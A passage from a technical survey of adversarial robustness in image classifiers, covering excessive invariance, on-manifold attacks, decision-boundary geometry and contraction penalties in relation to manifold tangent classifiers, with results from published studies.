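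In a further experiment, the two classes were spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network classified them with 100 percent accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues found flat slices through the space along which they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

Their explanation is that the cross-entropy error rewards a network for predicting the labels but not for using all the evidence. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the class. A ResNet then made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8 percent of test digits without the extra pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57.1 percent. A modified training objective reduced its error to 34.7 percent. Under this objective, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the discarded numbers, and the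 network learns to make that classifier fail.

### Small changes that alter the class

The images in these experiments could differ from the originals by any amount. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same kind of failure within the small perturbation budgets usual in robustness tests. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then measures these failures using human labels. In such a failure, called an invariance-based adversarial example, altering the input changes the class people assign to it but not the model's answer, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

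To alter an MNIST digit, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted training images from other classes and selected the closest match. They then moved the digit towards that match, within a fixed limit. One version of the attack limited how much any single pixel could change (the L-infinity norm), and another tried to change as few pixels as possible. They applied each version to 100 test images. Forty human evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an attack succeeded if at least 70 percent of the evaluators agreed on a new class.

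The table gives the success rates. For the successful images only, it also shows how often an undefended network and five networks designed for robustness chose the new class.

| Automated attack | Changed the class for people | Undefended network agrees | Robust networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

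The robust networks did worse than the undefended one in every row, though the middle row is based on only 21 images and some of the networks were not designed for the kind of change tested. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against perturbations of increasing size, agreement with people fell.

They also tested a defence that is mathematically proven to keep the original label for 87 percent of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is useful only if the original label is still right after the change. On the 100 images altered automatically within that limit, the network agreed with people 63 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent on 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

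The underlying problem is that pixel distance does not match human judgement. Suppose a perturbation of size 4 can turn an image of a 3 into an 8, while a harmless shift of the same image has size 6. A model that is robust to perturbations up to size 3 may misclassify the shifted image, while one that is robust up to size 6 must label the 8 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this conflict is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

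A tangent penalty does not rely on pixel distance alone, so it can treat a shift as harmless even if many pixels change. One experiment supports this. Networks that also learned to ignore small rotations and shifts agreed with people more often on the altered digits, though still less often than the undefended network when the training budget was large. Invariance along directions that preserve the class can therefore reduce excessive invariance elsewhere. However, those directions came from human knowledge, whereas the MTC has to find them in unlabelled data.

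### Later experiments on digits and photographs

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train one network against both perturbation-based and invariance-based examples. Ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy on perturbed digits from 0 to 88.9 percent but lowered its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-altered digits from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0 percent on the perturbed digits and 71.0 percent on the hand-altered ones, which is still worse than no defence on the latter. Each figure comes from about 100 images.

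Rauter and colleagues needed people to label their training images. When they used the attack algorithm's labels instead, further training reduced the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9 to 7.9 percent. Even for digits, it is hard to determine automatically whether a change alters the class.

Small perturbations can also change what people see in photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. They examined the 2,629 attacked images that it misclassified and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. In 39 percent of these, the model and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact numbers are uncertain.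 Excluding the 727 images would raise robust accuracy to 79.49 percent.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for large image changes that don't affect ImageNet classifiers' predictions. Their algorithm moves an image towards a picture of another class but removes the part of each step that would change the model's confidence. It turned a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier, which the model still classified as a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, some evidence suggests that robust training improves the match with human vision. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a study of images that leave a unit's response unchanged, reports that people recognised the images from robust networks more often than those from standard ones, though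 the robust networks' invariances remained idiosyncratic.

### How far these results apply to the MTC

None of these experiments includes an MTC, and MTC training differs substantially from theirs. Adversarial training suppresses changes in the output in every direction, out to a fixed distance, whereas the MTC's tangent penalty for MNIST covers 15 directions at each training image and applies only to very small steps.

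Keeping a class score flat along 15 directions is also not a severe restriction. With or without a tangent penalty, the score does not change, to first order, along any of the 783 directions at right angles to its gradient. The penalty does harm only if the change that alters the class lies largely within the 15 stored directions, because the gradient then has to turn away from that change. Penalising fewer directions reduces this risk but also gives less protection.

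The contraction penalty is more like adversarial training because it applies equally to all directions. However, reconstruction and fine-tuning can both preserve a direction that matters for the class.

It would be fairly simple to test directly whether the tangent penalty causes excessive invariance, because Tramèr and colleagues published their altered digits with the human labels. One could run these images through an MTC and through the same pretrained network fine-tuned without the penalty. If only the MTC were excessively invariant, the penalty would be the likely cause. If both networks failed equally, the cause would be something else, such as the cross-entropy error. One could also measure how much of each class-changing perturbation lies within the span of the tangents stored for that digit.

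### A straight step on a curved manifold

In the two-rings data of *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018), one class lies on a circle of radius 0.9 and the other on a circle of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Moving around either circle never changes the class, and a small step along a tangent leaves the distance from the centre unchanged to first order. An ideal classifier depends only on that distance, so its tangent penalty is zero.

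But a straight step of length $t$ along a tangent does not follow the circle. From a point on the inner circle, it ends at a distance

$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + t^2}$$

from the centre. The midline between the classes has radius 1.0, so a step of $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$ reaches it. A step of $\sqrt{1.21 - 0.81} \approx 0.63$ lands on the outer circle, in the other class. Straight outwards, along the normal direction, the same two destinations are only 0.1 and 0.2 away. From the outer circle, a tangent step of any length moves away from the inner class.

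Small steps are much safer. A step of 0.1 from the inner circle moves a point outwards by less than 0.006. Ten steps of 0.044, each along a freshly computed tangent, cover the same distance as one step of 0.44 but end at a radius of 0.91 instead of 1.0.

The MTC penalises a derivative at the training point, so the manifold's curvature does not make the penalty wrong there. But if the network is nearly linear around that point, a zero derivative keeps the output almost constant along the whole tangent line, including the part that lies in the other class. The CAE+H's penalty on changes in the Jacobian may make this extrapolation more likely.

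Tangent distance has a more obvious problem because its formula lets both inputs move any distance along their tangents. In two dimensions, any two tangent lines cross unless they are parallel, so the tangent distance between almost every pair of points is zero, whatever their classes. With a few tangents in a 784-dimensional space, the tangent planes rarely meet, but long moves along them are no more reliable than in two dimensions.

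### Data too sparse to define a manifold

If a 13-dimensional manifold curves enough that each dimension must be divided into three stretches to get nearly flat patches, it has $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, patches. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so most of these patches would contain none. A network that shares its weights across patches can still learn useful tangents, but only if what it learns on one patch is valid on the next.

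More data would not help with some tasks, because their inputs do not lie on a continuous manifold. Modular addition, for example, means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, and there are no inputs between 3 and 4. An encoder trained on such data would still have leading singular vectors, and the MTC procedure would store and penalise them like any others.

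Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study what a good classifier looks like in this situation. They write the class scores at an input as $f(x) = J_x x + b_x$, where $J_x$ is the Jacobian of the scores and $b_x$ an offset. A classifier is normal-aligned if, at every training input $x_i$,

$$J_{x_i} = c_i x_i^{\top}$$

for some vector $c_i$ with one entry per class. This matrix has rank one, so the scores respond to only one direction, that of the input vector itself. "Normal" does not mean normal to a data manifold here. For an image, moving along $x_i$ brightens or darkens all the pixels in proportion, which a tangent method would more naturally treat as a tangent direction.

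Walker and colleagues call a dataset sparse for a given kind of model if normal-aligned models of that kind exist and can change their error on each training example independently of the others. For inputs of length 1, a small network can achieve alignment with one hidden unit per example. The unit for $x_i$ computes the inner product of the input with $x_i$ and subtracts the threshold $(1 + m_i)/2$, where $m_i$ is the largest inner product between $x_i$ and any other training example. Among the training examples, only $x_i$ activates it. If $m_i = 0.5$, its activity is 0.25, so an output weight of 4 gives an output of 1. If $m_i = 0.98$, the activity is 0.01 and the weight must be 100. Denser data need larger weights, which makes this solution harder to learn under weight decay.

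Two theorems explain why alignment can be desirable. The first assumes sparse data, a convex, differentiable and non-negative error function, and a limit on the Jacobian and offset at every training input:

$$\|J_{x_i}\|_F^2 + \|b_{x_i}\|^2 \le \alpha .$$

Under these conditions, the classifier with the smallest training error is normal-aligned, because any part of the Jacobian perpendicular to $x_i$ counts towards the limit without changing the scores at $x_i$.

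The second theorem concerns the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It compares linear models that classify $x$ correctly as class $y$ and satisfy

$$\frac{|b_y - b_c|}{\|J^{(y)} - J^{(c)}\|} \le \lambda$$

for every other class $c$, where $J^{(y)}$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $y$. This constraint excludes the constant classifier, which no perturbation could change. The distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $c$ is then at most $\|x\| + \lambda$, and reaching this maximum requires the difference between the two rows to point along $x$. The normal-aligned classifier from the first theorem is the most robust by this measure.

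The result applies only to the linear approximation at each training input, and it would be undesirable for it to hold for the whole network. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels has length 10, so a classifier with the maximum robustness would keep its answer under any perturbation shorter than 10. The successful few-pixel attacks of Tramèr and colleagues changed 26 pixels on average, and changing 26 pixels gives a perturbation no longer than 5.1. The most robust classifier in the theorem's sense could therefore be excessively invariant.

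Whether data are sparse depends partly on the training method. In experiments on a subset of MNIST, Walker and colleagues found that more data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced normal alignment. Augmentation fills in the space around each example, which helps define some of the tangent directions that the original data were too sparse to define. With a fixed amount of CIFAR-10 data, larger networks showed stronger normal alignment.

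Walker and colleagues also turned the first theorem into a training method, GrokAlign, which penalises the size of the classifier's Jacobian and offset. They tested it on grokking, in which a network's test accuracy improves long after it has fitted the training data. Over ten random starts, GrokAlign reduced the average number of passes through the data before this improvement from 2,070 to 329 on MNIST with cross-entropy, from 2,000 to 101 on a parity task, and from 265 to 166 on modular addition. These results show faster training rather than greater robustness. A related change to the starting point of kernel models for tabular data improved robustness slightly, reducing the success rate of attacks from 71.6 to 68.3 percent, but test accuracy also fell from 84.9 to 83.2 percent.

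Like contraction, GrokAlign needs no estimate of the manifold. But Walker and colleagues found that, on 1,000 MNIST images, large penalties drove the Jacobians to zero and severely reduced accuracy.

### How defenders of tangent methods can reply

Cross-validation sets the strength of the MTC's tangent penalty and the number of directions, so a penalty that did obvious damage should end up weak or absent. In later experiments by Takhanov and colleagues, the best strength was sometimes zero, which suggests that this safeguard works.

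Validation catches only mistakes that appear in the validation set. All six networks in Tramèr and colleagues' comparison agreed with people on 99 percent of unaltered digits, including the networks that failed on most of the altered ones. Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) discusses augmentation that improves average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers the accuracy of some classes by as much as 20 percent. Most of the affected classes are ambiguous, appear together with another class or differ from it only in fine details.

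Using fewer tangents is another option. The MTC tends to rank high-variance directions first, so if the openings of a 3 vary little compared with its slant and position, a short list of tangents would probably leave out changes to them. But a class-changing direction with high variance would still rank near the top.

A more direct remedy is to estimate the tangents of each class separately, as Bengio, Monperrus and Larochelle did for digits. This keeps differences between 3s and 8s out of the tangents of the 3s. Genuine 3s still vary in the width of their openings, but a derivative penalty at those 3s still allows the output to change further away, before the openings close. Kirichenko and colleagues found that adapting the augmentation to each class improved accuracy on the classes that had suffered, which supports treating classes differently. However, each class has fewer examples from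 which to estimate its manifold. For datasets with many classes and few images of each, such as CIFAR-100, separating the classes may replace label-changing tangents with badly estimated ones.

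## Adversarial perturbations that leave the manifold

An attacker limited only by perturbation size can change an MNIST image in 784 independent directions. The MTC's tangent penalty covers 15 of them, so the protection it can offer against such an attacker depends on how much of the classifier's sensitivity originally lay in those 15 directions.

### Splitting the gradient

Let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the classifier makes an error when the margin falls below zero. The gradient $g$ of the margin splits into a tangent and a normal part, just as a perturbation does:

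$$g = g_T + g_N, \qquad \|g\|^2 = \|g_T\|^2 + \|g_N\|^2 .$$

If the margin is linear near $x$, the decision boundary is flat there. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches it points opposite the gradient $g$ and has length $m(x)/\|g\|$.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient has a tangent part of length 3 and a normal part of length 4. The whole gradient then has length 5, so a perturbation of length 0.20 reaches the boundary. A perfect tangent penalty would leave only the normal part and raise the length needed to 0.25. Removing the normal part instead would raise it to 0.33.

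In general, if a fraction $\tau$ of the squared length of the gradient is tangent, removing the tangent part multiplies the distance to the boundary by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \tau}} .$$

In the example, $\tau$ is 0.36 and the factor is 1.25. Doubling the distance would take a $\tau$ of 0.75. Random noise has on average 15/784, or about 2 percent, of its squared length in 15 tangent directions. If the gradient were no more tangent than that, a perfect tangent penalty would increase the distance by 1 percent. For L-infinity perturbations, the sum of the absolute entries of $g$ replaces its length, so the factors differ somewhat.

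This calculation also assumes that the penalty does not change the normal part. In the earlier two-weight example, the normal part grew and the classifier became easier to attack. There seems to be no published measurement of $\tau$ for an MTC, so the evidence has to come from other networks.

### Attacks on letters with a known manifold

To measure whether an attack leaves the manifold, researchers need to know where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore generated a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold is known exactly. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces to produce 960,000 training and 40,000 test images of 28 × 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold has six dimensions. They also used EMNIST (a larger dataset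 related to MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces).

Their ordinary attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example on FONTS, they searched for the six numbers that generate the image closest to it. That image was almost always the original test image, so the adversarial example was about as far from the manifold as from its starting point. On EMNIST, where the manifold is unknown, they approximated it around each image by the flat space through the image's 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result. They conclude that ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at a right angle.

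This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random perturbation would pass the same test, with less than 1 percent of its squared length in the six tangent directions of FONTS. Distance from the manifold is also an insensitive measure. On a flat manifold, a perturbation with 10 percent of its squared length in tangent directions still moves a point off the manifold by 95 percent of the perturbation's length. The attacks clearly do not concentrate on tangent directions, but it is less clear that they avoid them. The difference hardly matters for a tangent penalty, because even if $\tau$ were 10 percent, removing the tangent part would increase the distance to the boundary by only about 5 percent.

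Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. If the loss is constant on the manifold around $x$, its derivative along every tangent direction is zero, so its gradient must be normal to the manifold. A well-trained classifier nearly meets this condition because its loss is close to zero on all the data, but a nearly constant loss does not guarantee a nearly normal gradient. With two classes and a margin of 10, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005, and its gradient is the gradient of the margin multiplied by about −0.00005. That factor shrinks the tangent and normal parts equally, so the gradient can still be at any angle to the manifold.

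### Attacking and training along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold. If $z$ is the list of numbers that generates an image and $\text{dec}$ the function that draws it, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\eta = 0.3$. The attacker changes the numbers behind the image, such as its rotation, and never touches the pixels directly. For the datasets with unknown manifolds, a generative model with ten such numbers replaced the exact formula. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so that the attack could not turn a 5 into a genuine 6.

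The attack found errors on every dataset, though they were much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. Its changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the ordinary attack added what looked like random noise.

Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have occurred in the test set. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed, and for networks with only fully connected layers it stayed at nearly 100 percent whatever the test error.

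The same division appeared when they trained on adversarial examples. On-manifold adversarial training, which uses images from the attack above, clearly reduced the test error on FONTS, particularly with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Using worst-case shifts, rotations and similar known transformations instead of the generative models restored the benefit. Neither approach made the networks noticeably more robust to the ordinary attack. Training on ordinary adversarial examples did, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training.

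On-manifold adversarial training is closely related to the MTC's tangent penalty. Both train the classifier to make the same prediction as the input moves along the manifold, but adversarial training uses finite steps and the tangent penalty uses derivatives. The result therefore suggests that the MTC should have little or no protection against ordinary attacks, despite its lower test error on clean digits.

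When Stutz and colleagues trained a single generative model on all the classes together, on-manifold adversarial training slightly increased the test error on FONTS and EMNIST, even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1. Too many of the generated images had crossed into another class. This result is relevant to the MTC because its encoder, which finds the tangent directions, also learns from all the classes together and without labels, though its penalty applies only to infinitesimal steps.

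Stutz and colleagues conclude more broadly that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, given enough data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a similar result for classifiers of unlimited flexibility. With a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal boundary, or within a constant times $\epsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth. But their proof assumes that the data has positive density everywhere, so it does not cover data on a thin manifold. Their guarantee for finite samples also requires more than $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is $10^{1176}$ for 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

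### Errors between two spheres

A classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors close to every input on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

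They then attacked it with a search that moved each point back onto its sphere after every step, so that it never left the manifold. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A perfect boundary, halfway between the spheres, would be 0.15 away in the normal direction. An attacker confined to the manifold therefore had to move a point only slightly farther than an attacker free to leave it would have to against a perfect classifier.

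A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, and the network still made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point has a little of its length along every axis, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker moves the point towards the axes with the worst ones.

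Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible classifier of the spheres. If it misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.7 in a million. On this dataset, then, the only way to gain much robustness is to make far fewer errors.

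Much of this may not apply to images. In this dataset 499 of 500 directions are tangent, whereas few are in MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the limit is not what makes MNIST classifiers fragile. They constructed a set that contains 1 percent of the digits but has an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, so an error rate of 1 percent does not require errors to be close. Their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the sphere argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere.

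The amount of training data matters too. With unlimited fresh examples, the ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary. The search also found no errors in the two-layer network when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on data with fewer than 100 dimensions.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of attack on larger datasets. The latent attack, similar to that of Stutz and colleagues, changes the numbers that represent an image in a generative model, and the pixel attack is an ordinary one. The table gives accuracy in percent under each attack, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples from one or both attacks.

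| Trained on | MNIST, pixel | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, latent | ImageNet, pixel | ImageNet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.92 | 10.74 | 5.39 | 3.41 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 95.51 | 15.53 | 50.18 | 8.51 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks | 2.11 | 96.78 | 3.21 | 26.66 | 0.03 | 27.53 |
| Both | 95.70 | 96.03 | 49.77 | 28.54 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training against one attack gives almost no protection from the other. In the third row, which matters most for tangent methods, networks trained to resist changes along the (approximate) manifold classify at most 3.21 percent of images correctly under the pixel attack, no better than networks with no defence.

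Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones against both normally and adversarially trained networks. For normally trained networks, their table supports this only on CIFAR-10. The two attacks are also hard to compare, because the on-manifold attack works in latent space and has no limit on how much it changes the pixels.

A second experiment removed this problem by giving every attack the same L2 budget. For each class in CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues ranked directions by how much the images vary along them, then limited which ones the attack could use. A normally trained network was 92.14 percent accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 12 percent when the attack could use the 500 directions of highest variance, to 22 percent with the 500 of lowest variance, and to 5.27 percent with all 3,072. The high-variance directions were somewhat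 more useful to the attacker, but either set was enough to make the network misclassify most images.

These 500 directions only roughly approximate tangent directions, because they are the same for every image of a class and their number far exceeds the dimension of any likely manifold. The corresponding results for an adversarially trained network are difficult to interpret. Its reported accuracy is 58.74 or 66.43 percent when the attack can use 1,000 directions, but 73.22 percent under an unrestricted attack. At an equal budget, accuracy should not be higher under the unrestricted attack, which can make every change that the restricted one can.

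### Many directions off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, object that Gilmer and colleagues had too few samples to cover their spheres. They argue that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier is correct everywhere on the manifold, because of the manifold's codimension, the number of directions normal to it, which is about 771 for MNIST.

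A classifier that withstands every perturbation of length $\epsilon$ must be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole input space. Adversarial training controls the classifier only in balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training points, and when there are many normal directions, these balls fill very little of the tube. Almost all of the tube's volume is near its surface, and a ball around a training point reaches the surface only directly above that point. For a $k$-dimensional manifold in $d$ dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the fraction covered is at most proportional to

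$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d - k}\right)^{k/2}$$

for a fixed number of training points. On a 13-dimensional manifold, ten times as many normal directions reduce this bound by a factor of about 3 million. The theorem does not say that a network must fail in the uncovered part, only that its training examples do not determine what it does there.

They tested the idea on two circles, of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each and a varying number of extra coordinates that were always zero. Networks with standard training became easier to attack as the number of extra coordinates grew. In the plane, where there is one normal direction, 88 percent of adversarial perturbations were within 10 degrees of it. With 10, 100 and 500 normal directions, the share within 10 degrees of them was 97, 96 and 93 percent.

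In the plane, only 11 percent of random directions would come that close to the normal direction, so the attacks there are strongly biased towards it. With 500 normal directions, all but about one in 10,000 random directions would come that close, so 93 percent is low by comparison. High codimension can therefore make attacks look normal to the manifold simply because most directions are nearly normal to it.

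The extra coordinates also show where some of the sensitivity normal to the manifold comes from. In gradient descent, the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input coordinate it multiplies. If that coordinate is zero in every training image, the weight keeps its random starting value, and the network still responds to a coordinate that carried no information in training. A contraction penalty shrinks such weights, but a tangent penalty does not affect them.

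A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such weights, and it resisted the attacks on the circles almost perfectly. A step perpendicular to a flat manifold adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point on it, so the nearest of those points stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested MNIST images perturbed by up to 0.5 per pixel to fool an adversarially trained network. They report that the network's accuracy fell to 0 percent, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78 percent. But an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, often with digits that had begun to look like another class.

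### Tilted boundaries

Codimension explains why there is room for errors off the manifold, but not why the boundary passes so close to the data. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) suggests one explanation, that a classifier tilts its boundary to fit a few difficult training examples.

Suppose two classes lie around $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, and a second coordinate $x_2$ is nearly zero for all the data. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + c\,x_2$ is accurate for a wide range of values of $c$. With $c = 0$, a typical input at $(1, 0)$ is 1 unit from the boundary. If the training set also includes an unusual example of the positive class at $(-0.1, 0.02)$, the classifier gets it right only if $c$ is greater than 5. Increasing $c$ to just above 5 hardly changes the answers for the other training points, but it moves the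 boundary to less than 0.20 from the typical input. All the new sensitivity is in the low-variance direction, so a penalty on sensitivity in the high-variance direction would not help.

Strong regularisation prevents the tilt by penalising large values of $c$. According to Tanay and Griffin, as regularisation gets stronger, a linear classifier approaches one that picks the class with the nearest average. In an example from MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues cut off a region along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The region contained only 0.01 percent of the data, yet it was on average 0.084 away from a digit. A classifier that was wrong throughout that region would lose almost no accuracy but have an error close to nearly every image.

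The mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They instead offer an explanation that applies to deep networks.

### Dimpled boundaries

Shamir and colleagues trained a network on two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a flat sheet in the middle of a three-dimensional box. Early in training, the decision boundary moved close to the whole sheet. It then developed shallow dimples, passing just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the classes. The same two phases appeared with a line of data in the plane.

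Shallow dimples are possible because the network's score changes steeply in the normal direction. If the score rises by 10 per unit of height above the boundary, a dimple 0.1 deep gives a training example a margin of 1. If it rises by only 1, the dimple must be 1 deep for the same margin, and the boundary has to bend sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes. The steep slope makes training easier, but with a dimple only 0.1 deep, a step of just over 0.1 in the normal direction changes the network's answer.

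This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise instead of the class they lead to, since they point away from all real images. It also accounts for a puzzling result from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They trained a network only on adversarial images, each with the wrong label that the attack had produced, and it still classified many ordinary images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cat images. The attack moves each cat image down by $2\epsilon$, and the image is given the other label. To fit that label, the second network's boundary has to pass above the moved images. If its dimples are also $\epsilon$ deep, it ends up $\epsilon$ below the original images, where the first boundary was.

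The argument for why training should behave this way is informal, and the clearest illustrations use data in two or three dimensions. For real images, the manifold in this account is the output of an autoencoder. On-manifold errors do not contradict the model, but it does little to explain them.

### Measured boundaries

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification, then the shortest at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, the perturbations became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. In random combinations of these directions,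 the boundary was usually not much further away. This result excludes combinations for which no valid image reached the boundary, which made up as much as 60 percent of the total. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples occupy small isolated pockets.

They did not divide the directions into tangent and normal ones, but any 50-dimensional space contains at least 35 dimensions at right angles to any 15 given directions. If an MTC's boundaries were similar, an attacker who could not use its 15 tangents would still have at least 35 other directions to choose from. Training with the penalty could also change the boundary in those directions, for better or worse.

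Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between test images. This is some evidence against the dimpled-manifold account, since Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples and so make the boundary turn more sharply. The sharp turns could still lie elsewhere, because Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at a limited number of points.

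In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes how much data lies within a given distance of failure from a particular attack's ability to reach that failure. The work is purely theoretical, but the distinction applies to the experiments above. Stutz and colleagues may have found on-manifold errors harder to obtain because the errors were rarer or because searching through a generative model was less efficient.

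### After normal sensitivity has fallen

Adversarial training seems to change the balance between the two kinds of sensitivity. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the data manifold, and that training against stronger attacks brings them closer still. The paper's conjectured explanation is that adversarial training removes the tilt of the boundary, leaving a gradient that points along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues predict the same shift for a different reason. In their account, the shortest path across the boundary no longer leads straight off the manifold once the dimples are deep enough.

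A tangent penalty would help much more if another method had already reduced the normal part of the gradient. In the example with a margin of 1, suppose the normal part has fallen from 4 to 1 while the tangent part is still 3. The boundary is then 0.32 away, and removing the tangent part increases that distance to 1.0. This is a gain of more than a factor of three, compared with a factor of 1.25 when the normal part was 4.

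## Contraction penalties as a defence against adversarial attack

Contraction seems well suited to reducing a classifier's sensitivity to directions normal to the data manifold. But Rifai and colleagues penalised only the encoder, and only before fine-tuning, so the penalty did not constrain the finished classifier. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) applied the penalty during supervised training, after finding that putting an autoencoder in front of a classifier to clean up perturbed images made the combined system easier to attack than the classifier alone.

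### The Deep Contractive Network

A Deep Contractive Network is an ordinary classifier whose training includes a penalty on its sensitivity to the input. Ideally, training would minimise

$$\sum_{x} \Big( L(x) + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}(x) \right\|_F \Big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $o(x)$ the network's output. Compared with the CAE objective, the classification loss replaces the reconstruction error, and the Jacobian covers the whole network instead of the encoder. The norm is also not squared.

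Gu and Rigazio considered this penalty too expensive to compute, so they penalised each layer separately:

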